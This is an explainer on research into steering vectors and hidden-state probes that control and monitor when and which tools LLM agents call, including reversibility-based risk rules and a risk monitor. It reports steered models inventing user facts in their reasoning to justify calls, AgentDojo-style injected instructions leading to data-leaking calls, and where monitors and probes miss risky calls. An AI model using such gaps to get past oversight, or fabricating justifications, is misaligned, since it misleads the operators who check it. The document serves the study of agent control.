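| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 |
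| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0 | 35.5 | 95.5 | 45.0 |

Granite, a model from IBM, responded far less than the other six models to new tools and implied requests. But in the long conversations, its vector stopped 95.5% of calls, more than in any other model except Qwen3-14B. An operator could not have predicted one column of this table from another. For the new tools, the researchers also had to adjust the length of each vector using labelled examples from the new domain, which an operator would need to collect.

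Building the vector from similar material doesn't guarantee success either. The Qwen3.5-4B vector came from telecom conversations in the same benchmark, but it induced a call in only 7.5% of the turns where the model would have replied in text.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons why a fixed vector fails in new contexts. The direction that matters may change with the context, the vector may be entangled with other features, or different cases may need different strengths. Strength was clearly part of Granite's problem, because raising it to 1.5 times the original increased the share of calls stopped on implied requests from 35.5% to 88.5%.

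Stronger steering has side effects, though. At the same setting, a random vector stopped 27.5% of Granite's calls and 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's. When a random vector has that much effect, part of the apparent control probably comes from damage to the model.

In the telecom conversations, subtracting the vector lowered Qwen3-8B's logit for the call token by 5.55 on average, not much less than the 7.48 in the coding test. The model still made most of the calls, likely because the call token had a bigger lead over the alternatives in these conversations. The researchers used only the original strength there, so it's unclear whether a higher strength would have worked.

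### Steering as a dial

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, built a similar vector without matched prompts. Their August paper treats it as a dial that an operator can set while the model runs:

1. The model receives a few thousand questions on obscure facts, arithmetic, and strings and dates, with a search tool, a calculator and Python available.
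2. For each question, the software records the log-probability that the reply opens with a tool call.
3. Within each type of question, the researchers take the top and bottom 10% by this measure. The vector v is the average hidden state of the top group minus that of the bottom group, at the last token of the prompt.
4. At one chosen layer, the software replaces every hidden state h with h + αv. The number α is the setting of the dial.

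The steering experiment used five models and 600 test questions. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of the questions and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 83%. At α = −2, no model made any calls. At α = +2, the rate was 82% for Qwen3-4B and 100% for the other four.

Steering the models to search more made them much more accurate on tasks that need a search. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B with live web search on factual questions about the most obscure 10% of subjects in PopQA, a public question set. Its accuracy rose from 29% with no searches to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. Steering combined with a prompt that encouraged searching reached 58%. In a comparison of all five models, accuracy rose from 18–34% without searches to 44–52%.

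The paper concludes that the model makes the extra calls on questions it can't answer. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because a search is likely to help with almost any question in a set chosen for obscurity. Requiring a search every time, which serving programs such as vLLM allow, might have done as well, but the researchers compared steering only with the unsteered model and with prompts. At α = +2, four of the five models called a tool on every question in the mixed test, so they weren't selecting which questions to search for.

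A different experiment supports their claim better. Without steering, Google's Gemma 4 E4B searched for 95% of the obscure subjects and 69% of the well-known ones. When the researchers deleted the part of each hidden state that lies along the vector, the rates rose to 99% and 97%, so the model searched for well-known subjects almost as often as obscure ones. Some information about which questions need a search therefore seems to lie along the vector.

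The dial works only within a limited range. At α = +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in the condition where it already called tools most readily. At high settings, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS 20B wrote calls with invalid tool names. In some layers, a stronger setting has a weaker effect. At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, for example, α = −2 lowered the log-probability of a call by 11.6, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9. The effect was strongest and most orderly in layers 21 to 24.

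### What suppression costs

Reducing tool calls saves money only if the model can manage without them. The same group, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), had tested this in July in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They told models to write every step of their work under a heading, such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. Each heading starts with three hash signs. For each tool, they took the hidden state at the hash signs before "Reasoning", subtracted the state at the hash signs before the tool's name, and averaged the difference over worked examples. Adding the resulting vector whenever the model starts a heading makes it less likely to choose that tool.

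The table shows the average calls per question and the percentage accuracy before and after suppression. The mathematics questions came with a code tool, and the time questions needed up-to-date information from a search.

| Model | Mathematics: calls | Mathematics: accuracy | Time: calls | Time: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3 → 11.8 | 1.67 → 1.12 | 49 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0 → 48.3 | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56 → 45 |
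| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0 → 43.5 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59 → 47 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0 → 65.4 | 1.73 → 1.48 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5 → 63.2 | 2.08 → 1.90 | 63 → 49 |

In mathematics, four of the models lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points while making far fewer calls, so many of the calls they stopped making were redundant. Mistral-Small lost 10.6 points, perhaps because it had made the fewest calls to begin with and more of them were useful. For every 100 fewer calls, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 2 correct answers in mathematics and 20 on the time questions, while Mistral-Small lost about 7 and 52.

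A third set of tasks left out details that the agent should have asked the user for. Suppression sharply reduced performance on these tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, one score for recovering the missing details fell from 54.8 to 16.3.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses on time questions to the models skipping searches they needed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points although its average number of calls didn't fall, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 14 points while making only 18 fewer calls per 100 questions. Either steering shifted calls from questions that needed them to questions that didn't, or it also harmed something else, such as how the models worded their searches or used the results.

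The opposite intervention removes the suppressing component from the hidden states. It increased calls for every model in every domain, and accuracy fell again. On the time questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.05 calls to 3.87, and its accuracy fell from 56% to 44%. In the August result, however, more searches brought more correct answers. The August comparison went from no searches to about one per question, while the July models already searched more than once per question before the intervention.

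### One direction or several

The two papers also seem to differ on what the vectors represent. The August paper describes a single direction that controls calls to any tool, while the July paper describes a much messier geometry.

Chen and colleagues found that hidden states just before a tool heading varied widely in their alignment with the July vector, with two separate peaks. If the vector marked a clean "no tool" direction, these states should all point away from it. The researchers also compared the vectors for code, search and asking the user. The cosine similarities were between 0.32 and 0.64, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Of the 10% of dimensions with the largest values in each vector, only 4% to 7% were common to all three. They concluded that the tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

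These numbers are compatible with anything from a substantial common component to almost none. Three random selections of 10% of the dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.4%, so the observed overlap is more than ten times what chance would give. But all three vectors start from a Reasoning state and subtract a tool state. If these states were all the same length and at right angles to one another, the shared starting point alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.5.

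In a more direct test in the August paper, Chen and colleagues used the vector they had built with search, a calculator and Python to suppress calls to six other tools, including email and a database. For five of the six, it worked better than a vector of the same length built for that tool.

The two results may differ because of where the researchers read the state. In the August set-up, every tool call opens with the same token, so the state just before it only has to determine whether the model calls a tool. In the July set-up, the word after the hash signs names the tool, so the state at the hash signs also has to determine which tool the model calls. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* treats the choice between tools as a separate steering problem.

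When the researchers set the component along the August direction to the same value for every question, raising that value increased Gemma 4 E4B's call rate from 1% to 100%. In Qwen3-4B, it increased the rate only from 1% to 16%, compared with 82% when they added the vector instead. Other differences between questions must also affect whether Qwen3-4B calls a tool.

The July paper contains the clearest evidence that a readable signal may be a poor means of control. On Llama-3.1-70B, a trained probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers steered with the probe's direction, the model still made 1.235 calls per mathematics question, compared with 1.680 for a random direction of the same length. The difference of averages had a lower AUROC, 0.945, but steering with it reduced calls to 0.235, so an operator who chose a steering vector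 by its probe score would have picked the less effective one.

The effect of the July vectors also depends on the output format. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a vector built from the hash-sign headings removed 92.9% of calls in that format and 63.9% when the model had to write its actions as JSON. A vector built from JSON actions removed only 15.5% of calls in the heading format. A firm that changes its format rules should expect to rebuild the vector and measure its effect again.

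### Before the written reasoning starts

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Gong and colleagues turned this reasoning off, and the August study had to bypass it in models that always reason first. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) left it on and probed two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks of tool-call decisions, When2Call and BFCL.

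Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probe predicted whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models encode the decision before they deliberate, but a classifier given only the prompt text might also predict many of these outcomes. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and part of BFCL consists of requests that don't fit any of the listed tools. The paper doesn't report results for such a classifier.

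In *Why2Speak*, a related experiment by Mendi and Bent (2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe for this decision had an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. When Mendi and Bent trained the model to answer without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The same base model can apparently make this decision before the reply starts or during the reasoning, depending on how it was trained and run.

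The difficulty of the task probably matters too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using probes to predict their final answers before they began reasoning. The probes were almost perfect on questions about anachronisms (scores of 0.988 to 1.000) but less accurate on logical deduction (0.688 to 0.878), where written reasoning improved the answers most. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) followed GPT-OSS 20B through mathematics problems and found that its provisional answer changed during the early steps and then settled. Later steps seemed to have no influence on the result. A request that obviously matches a tool is more like the anachronism questions, while one that requires weighing several conditions against each other, such as a disputed refund, may be more like the deduction problems.

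Probes with near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning may detect only that a tool call is about to appear. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B as it worked through several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. The hidden state mainly carried the word the model was about to write. However, Qwen3-8B showed the reverse on a set of general-knowledge questions. Detecting an upcoming tool call is enough to block it, but doesn't show when the model settled on it.

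### What the reasoning does after a flip

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models, using a vector equal to the average state before reasoning on tasks that ended in a call, minus the average on tasks that did not. The table shows how many decisions out of 100 the vector reversed at the highest strength they tried.

| Model and benchmark | Calls stopped | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
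| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none, so the vector's direction matters. The reversals don't show that the state before the reasoning was responsible, because the software kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the same vector reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call, 18 and 29, possibly because a long stretch of reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on.

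Two other language models then compared the written reasoning with and without steering. They were told the steering direction, which may have influenced their judgements. Both assigned the same category to 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the written reasoning justified the call with invented facts, values or wishes of the user. In the other five, it mentioned a real obstacle and dismissed it.

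In one example, a user asked the agent to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music, but with steering, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

Suppressing calls usually left more visible traces in the reasoning. The two judges agreed on 27 of the calls stopped in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 18 of them the reasoning had become longer and more hesitant. For example, a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton originally led straight to a search. Under steering, the model wrote nearly three times as much, treated the missing state as a problem, and asked the user for more details. But in 7 of the 27, the reasoning fluently supported the new decision with no sign of conflict.

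An operator who steers an agent therefore can't rely on its written reasoning to reveal a bad result, because the agent may write a plausible reason for a call that the steering vector caused.

### The rate of calls and the single call

In these experiments, the researchers controlled how often a model calls tools. Gong and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether a call picks the right tool, has valid arguments or completes the task. Their vector acts on the token that opens a call, before the model writes the tool's name and arguments.

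This is a serious limitation for the appliance firm. Suppose its agent makes 300 useful calls to read_account and 10 wrongful calls to issue_refund in a day. If subtracting a tool-call vector stopped 36.7% of each kind of call, the overall rate in the telecom conversations, it would prevent about 4 wrongful refunds and block about 110 useful lookups. To stop only the refunds, the firm needs a signal that separates them from the lookups.

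The dial is better suited to an agent that answers too many questions about return periods from memory. If searching the help pages uses few resources and does no harm, the firm could turn up the agent's tendency to call tools and check that accuracy improves. It would have to take issue_refund off the list of tools while the dial is turned up, because the same setting would also make refunds more likely.

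## Which tool the model picks, and early signs of a wrong choice

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, researchers from University College London and the company Holistic AI build a signal that distinguishes between tools, as the appliance firm needs. Building it requires two or three example requests per tool and no training.

### One vector per tool

The method has four steps:

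1. For each tool, the researchers run a few requests that should lead to it and copy the hidden state at the last prompt token. The prompt already contains the opening of the call, so the next thing the model writes is a tool name.
2. They average these states. The result is the tool vector.
3. To read a new request, they compare its hidden state with every tool vector by cosine similarity and pick the closest.
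4. To steer from one tool to another, they subtract the first tool's vector from the second's and add a multiple of the difference, usually 0.7, to the hidden state. They do this once, at the last prompt token.

This example uses invented hidden states with only two numbers each. Two requests for read_account give (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the vector for read_account is their average, (3, 1). Two requests for issue_refund give (1, 3) and (1, 5), so the vector for issue_refund is (1, 4). A new request gives (3, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the read_account vector and 0.74 with the issue_refund vector, so the readout is read_account.

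The direction from read_account to issue_refund is (1, 4) − (3, 1) = (−2, 3). Adding 0.7 times this direction to (3, 2) gives (1.6, 4.1). The similarity is now 0.64 with read_account and 0.99 with issue_refund, so the model should name the refund tool. The firm would want to turn a refund into a lookup instead, so it would add the opposite direction, (2, −3).

### How often the call changes

The main experiment used 15 made-up tools, which form 210 ordered pairs, and requests that weren't used to build the vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. Most targets didn't suit the request, so these figures measure control over the name, not whether the call was right.

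Much of the shortfall arises because the researchers steered at the last layer, where the change affects only the scores for the next token. After that token, the model continues from the unedited prompt. Four of the tools had names starting with "get". Steering a weather request towards get_news makes the model write "get", which it would have written anyway, and it then finishes the name as get_weather. None of the eight models switched between any two of these four tools.

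The same thing happened with tools from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. In three models, last-layer steering switched 41% to 75% of calls when the two tool names started with different words, and none of 116 when they shared a first word. The appliance firm's four tools all start with different words, but if it added issue_voucher, it could not expect this method to switch a refund call to a voucher call. The researchers got around the problem by writing the shared part of the name into the prompt and steering after it. This switched the call in at least 31 of 36 trials among the "get" tools, although directly raising the next token's score might have worked as well.

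Control also weakens in more realistic settings. When the researchers raised the number of tools from 15 to 150, the success rate in three models fell from 63–75% to 20–25%. In stored customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, steering switched 31–43% of calls. GPT-4o had produced those conversations, and each test model took over for only one call, so the result doesn't show whether a steered agent could finish a task.

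An operator who only wants a particular tool name has easier options, such as vLLM's setting that names the function. On the 15 made-up tools, forcing the first token of the target tool's name worked for more pairs than last-layer steering did in all three models compared (137 against 120 for Gemma 3 4B, for example).

Changing the tool's name also means the model must generate arguments for a tool the user didn't ask for. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 4B the request "Set alarm for 7am" and steered it to the directions tool, it generated a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". Supplying the tool's name directly had similar effects on the arguments. A firm that pushed its agent towards issue_refund by either method could end up refunding an order that doesn't exist.

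### The model's choice or the user's request?

A tool vector is an average over requests, so it may reflect only their topics. This matters to the firm because a message about a refund can properly lead to a lookup, a payment or a refusal, and a readout based only on topic would be the same in all three cases.

The comparison with a text encoder makes this a serious objection. On BFCL, an encoder given only the request identified the right tool 81% of the time, while the tool-vector readouts did so 53% to 82% of the time across seven models. The instruction-tuned models wrote the right name in 90% to 95% of their own calls, so the readouts predicted their behavior poorly. On MetaTool, a benchmark where each request comes with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75% and the readouts scored 43%, 72% and 77%.

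Steering in the middle layers appears to do more than raise the score of the target tool's name. The researchers compared the steering direction with an "output direction", which only raises that score. In the middle layers, out of about 200 pairs, the steering direction switched the choice in 92 for Gemma 3 4B, 125 for Qwen3-4B and 53 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 22, 49 and 9 for the output direction. Removing the part of the steering direction that raises the names' scores left at least 92% of its switches intact. At the last layer, the output direction worked at least as well as the steering direction, and removing the same part eliminated nearly all the switches, so steering there may only raise the name's score.

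So the vectors influence the choice before the model turns it into a word. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the tool would also change if the vectors changed how the model interpreted the user's request.

A second reply comes from tests with tools that all belong to one subject. The airline part of τ-bench has 14 tools, 11 of them specific to airlines. Steering between airline-specific tools still produced the target tool's full name in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 70% and 60% over all pairs. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the state just before the tool name in multi-turn conversations. For five models, the probe picked the right tool 61% to 89% of the time from five to nine options, while always guessing the most common tool would have been right 22% to 38% of the time. The broad subject can't explain these results, but a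 text encoder might also separate "cancel my flight" from "book me a flight", because the two requests differ in meaning.

A better test keeps the request the same and changes the model's choice. On MetaTool, shuffling the ten tools in the prompt sometimes made the model pick a different one. A predictor that uses only the request and the set of tools cannot track this change. Gemma 3 4B's readout matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen3-4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Qwen3-4B passed when they read a middle layer after the opening of the answer, but they tried that only after seeing the first results. These results are decent evidence that the readout tracks something beyond the request in Gemma 3 4B, and weaker evidence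 that it does in Qwen3-4B.

### A warning from two close candidates

Tool vectors might still help catch mistakes, because the model may be more likely to pick the wrong tool when a request is almost equally close to two. With the invented vectors above, the request at (3, 2) has similarities of 0.96 and 0.74, a gap of 0.22. A request at (2, 2.2) has similarities of 0.87 and 0.88, a gap of 0.01, so it would be a candidate for review.

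On BFCL, ranking calls by this gap gave an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 for wrong tool choices, but the researchers found that a rule using no model did nearly as well. Many BFCL tools had no spare example request, so their vectors came from their descriptions. On lists where only one tool had example requests, the gap was about four times as wide, and the three models together made one error in 701 calls. Nearly all the errors were on the other lists, so the rule of flagging every call on those lists gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. The table shows how much of the signal remains within those lists.

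| Model | Wrong calls | Gap, all lists | Rule using no model | Gap, comparable lists only | Text encoder's gap, comparable lists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The exact values are uncertain because there were so few errors, but they give no evidence that the hidden states work better than the text. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each candidate's full name also did better than the gap, at 0.84 to 0.89 over all lists, but this comparison takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt.

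MetaTool is a fairer test because every tool has example requests and each model made more than 250 errors. The gap had an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.53 for Qwen3-4B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for the text encoder. Holding back the 30% of Gemma's calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 56% of its errors and delayed 140 correct calls out of 995.

The readout is much worse at repairing a call than at flagging one. The researchers took the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's BFCL calls with the smallest gaps and replaced each with the readout's choice, which corrected one call and spoiled 19. Then, in 20 live airline tasks, they overrode the model whenever the readout picked a different tool and the call's arguments fitted that tool. Four of the five models tested completed fewer tasks. The changes ranged from −30 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, which went from 11 completed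 tasks to 5, to +5 for Qwen3-4B, which went from 10 to 11. None of the changes was statistically significant, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out substantial harm.

### Probes trained on wrong calls

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, trains a classifier on both correct and wrong calls, whereas tool vectors use no examples of mistakes. The calls were to calculators for finance, health, shopping and similar purposes, and a call counted as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the reference. The paper's definition covers five kinds of error: an invented tool, an unsuitable tool, invalid arguments, missing arguments, and answering without the tool. The classifier is a small neural network that reads the last layer and has to detect all five with a single score.

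Its accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4%. Because most calls are correct, accuracy is hard to interpret without comparisons. The table adds two: labelling every call correct, with results calculated from the class counts, and running the model three times to see whether the calls agree. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy: probe | Accuracy: label all correct | Accuracy: three runs | Wrong calls caught: probe | Wrong calls caught: three runs |
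|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86 | 76 | 95 | 53 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 57 | 94 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 7B | 74 | 83 | 94 | 62 | 45 |

For Qwen 7B, the probe was less accurate than labelling every call correct, and about two thirds of its alarms were false. However, it caught more of that model's errors than the three runs did. Healy and colleagues conclude that their probe has higher recall than the repeated runs for all three models, but the probe recall they use is an average over correct and wrong calls. The probe's real advantage is that it needs only one run. Its scores may also be too high, because the class counts for two of the models add up to all 2,411 calls, although only a fifth were meant for testing.

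*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* describes a broader experiment that tested 18 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL tasks, with linear probes trained at every fifth layer. The researchers sorted wrong calls into six types: unparseable text, wrong data types, invented names, unnecessary calls, missing arguments, and plausible but wrong values. For the models that called tools reliably, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models of about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those of 70 billion. The probes worked best in the middle to late layers, which suggests that Healy and colleagues lost some accuracy by using the last layer.

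Two features of the benchmark weaken this result as evidence about tool choice. In 550 of the 750 tasks the model had only one tool available, so most errors concerned arguments. The errors were also concentrated in tasks with Java and JavaScript tools. Qwen3-8B got about 4% of the Python tasks wrong, but 39% (59 of 150) of the Java and JavaScript ones. A rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript task, whatever the call, would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for this model. The probes may also rely partly on the tool's language.

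The researchers also tested whether a probe can detect types of error it hasn't seen. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and unparseable text, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types, and then swapped the two groups. Many of the probes scored above 0.75 in both directions, and scores were higher for larger models. This is encouraging for operators who can't list every possible error in advance, but both groups of errors came from the same tasks, so the programming language could have helped the probes here too.

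Programming language can't explain the results on Glaive, a larger set of Python calls that Healy and colleagues also used. Probes for five models scored 0.92 to 0.98 there. However, when the researchers trained probes for wrong values on Glaive and tested them on BFCL, or the reverse, the probes scored only about 0.70 to 0.75 at the best layers. Probes therefore seem to transfer less well to a new dataset than to a new type of error.

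Catching most errors would also interrupt many correct calls. On BFCL, a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls also flagged 50% to 60% of correct ones for the smaller models and about 34% for the largest.

Probes do less well still on multi-step tasks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested three models on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. On ordinary runs, probes that read the last layer before the call had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for the average entropy of the call's tokens, which measures how widely the model's probabilities were spread over possible tokens. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but in one changed condition a probe ranked calls worse than chance while entropy still worked. Entropy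 is available only after the model has written the call, but the call can still be stopped before it runs.

### The right tool with the wrong arguments

Suppose the agent correctly decides to refund order 5521, but enters $189 when the blender cost $89. The call would pass a format check because the amount is a valid number. Argument errors in strong models are usually of this kind. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited seven frontier models in *Getting the Parameters Right* and found that only 2.1% of failed calls broke the tool's format rules, while the rest were correctly formatted but contained wrong values.

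Yu and colleagues give the model the correct tool, so only the arguments can be wrong. Their main benchmark comes from cloud networking, where a value may be nested several levels deep, depend on another argument, or come from the result of an earlier call. Their linear probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes each value and predicts whether that value will be correct. Unlike a score for the whole call, it can show which argument is suspect. Its AUROC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

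The probe kept almost all of its accuracy after the researchers trained the model further, but on a different dataset its AUROC was only 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yu and colleagues therefore train a new probe for every domain. The appliance firm would need its own set of refund calls with verified amounts.

The probe can also help choose between several attempts at the same call. The model writes up to 13 versions, the probe scores every value in each, and the software selects a version or assembles one from the best parts. For a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of cloud-networking calls with every argument right from 35.8% to 44.4%, so more than half still contained an error. The average gain over two benchmarks was between four and five points, with and without fine-tuning.

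So far, steering has not helped to change a call's arguments. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the researchers tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in Gemma 3 4B's calls while keeping the tool the same, but no argument changed in any of the 30 trials. They steered only at the end of the prompt, so steering at the argument itself might work better.

None of these experiments used refund amounts. A probe might catch the $189 if the model was uncertain which of two prices in the customer's account to use, but it could not catch a partial refund recorded only in another system. As with the return period, the harness can check the amount against the firm's records. A probe is more useful where no such record exists, as with the wording of a search. However, the experiments scored arguments against known right answers, and a search may have many good wordings.

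## How risky the next call is, and reducing harmful calls

The risk of a tool call depends on whether the operator can undo it and whether it affects anyone outside the organisation. Risk is separate from error. If the appliance firm's agent searches the help pages with a badly worded query, the mistake has almost no consequences. A correct refund of $89 is riskier because money leaves the firm.

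A call's risk is also separate from whether the request is harmful. Suppose a man asks the agent for his former wife's address, which the agent can look up with `read_account`. A monitor that flags only irreversible calls would allow the lookup because it changes nothing, but the harm comes when the agent gives him the address.

### Grading calls by what can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades calls from R0 to R4. An R0 call only reads. An R1 call is exactly reversible. This requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An R2 call leaves a limited difference that the operator accepts. By default, destructive changes inside a closed system count as R3. R4 covers disclosure to outsiders, even in a message the sender can delete, and any call the scheme doesn't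 recognise.

For the appliance firm, `search_help` is R0 and `send_email` is R4. `issue_refund` can't be R1, because the firm can't take the money back without the customer's cooperation.

People can reasonably disagree about these grades. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 real tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. One reason for the differences was disagreement over whether to count incidental notifications to outsiders, and a probe trained on such labels would learn whichever view the labels reflect.

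The risk of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending an email is riskier after the agent has read private records. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that asks for approval when an agent has read data and then makes a call that could send data out. They applied it to recorded runs from τ²-Bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The rule stopped the responsible call in all 29 attacks where they could identify that call, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. It asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. However, it caught the 11 extra calls only because it treated web visits as a possible way to leak data.

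*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks tool calls that score too low for reversibility. For each tool, a person first records which other tool, if any, would undo its effects, with a weight w for confidence in that entry. An exact inverse scores w, a partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible or external effect scores 0. If undoing a call takes several steps, the call gets the score of the lowest-scoring step. For example, a partial remedy with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so the software blocks the call because the threshold is 0.80.

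This rule improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and τ²-Bench domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on retail tasks, where GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, but barring an agent from irreversible actions evidently makes it less useful for retail tasks.

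### The Barclays monitor

None of these rules uses the model's hidden states. Tatsat and Shater, the two Barclays researchers, try to predict the next call's risk from hidden states before the model writes the call.

The hidden states first go through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts each one into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is called a feature. For example, a hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5) might become (0, 0, 1.8, 0, 0, 0.4), where the third feature is usually nonzero in text about passwords. The features are meant to be easier for a person to understand than the original numbers.

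The monitor works as follows:

1. The software averages the hidden states over the last 32 tokens before the agent acts, at six layers of GPT-OSS 20B or four layers of Gemma 3 27B.
2. Publicly available autoencoders convert the averages into features, of which each probe uses between 200 and 2,000.
3. One linear probe predicts whether the next step needs a tool. Another predicts whether the call will be low, medium or high risk.
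4. The software allows the step, sends it for review or blocks it. For example, it could pause the agent if the need score is high but no call is planned, and ask a person to approve a high-risk call.

Step 4 is a proposal. Tatsat and Shater measured how well the probes predict, but did not test whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes.

The training data is NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains recorded multi-step agent runs. A step counts as needing a tool if the next action in the record is a tool call. Unlike When2Tool's labels, these labels don't depend on what the particular model can do without tools.

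On new Nemotron steps, the need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half the steps needed a tool, so both figures are well above chance. For GPT-OSS, the probe correctly flagged 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't.

The risk probe's accuracy looks better, at 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But most calls in the data are low risk, and a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The counts for GPT-OSS are more informative:

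| True risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 calls) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 calls) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 calls) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. It also rated 69 calls as high-risk in total, and 49 of those ratings were correct. Always answering "low" would have found none of the high-risk calls. But the probe rated 17 high-risk calls as low, and those would probably go ahead without review under the proposed scheme.

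The labels are a bigger problem than the accuracy. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk by keyword, which put 920 tools in the low tier, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. Some of the results are odd, such as a tool called run-code being rated medium while python_exec is rated high. If each tool has a single tier, as these counts suggest, the harness could match the labels perfectly by looking up the tier after the model writes the tool's name and before the call runs.

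A probe could in principle rate a $5,000 refund as riskier than a $5 one, which a lookup by tool name can't do. But these labels put both refunds in the same tier, so training on them doesn't reward the probe for distinguishing the two.

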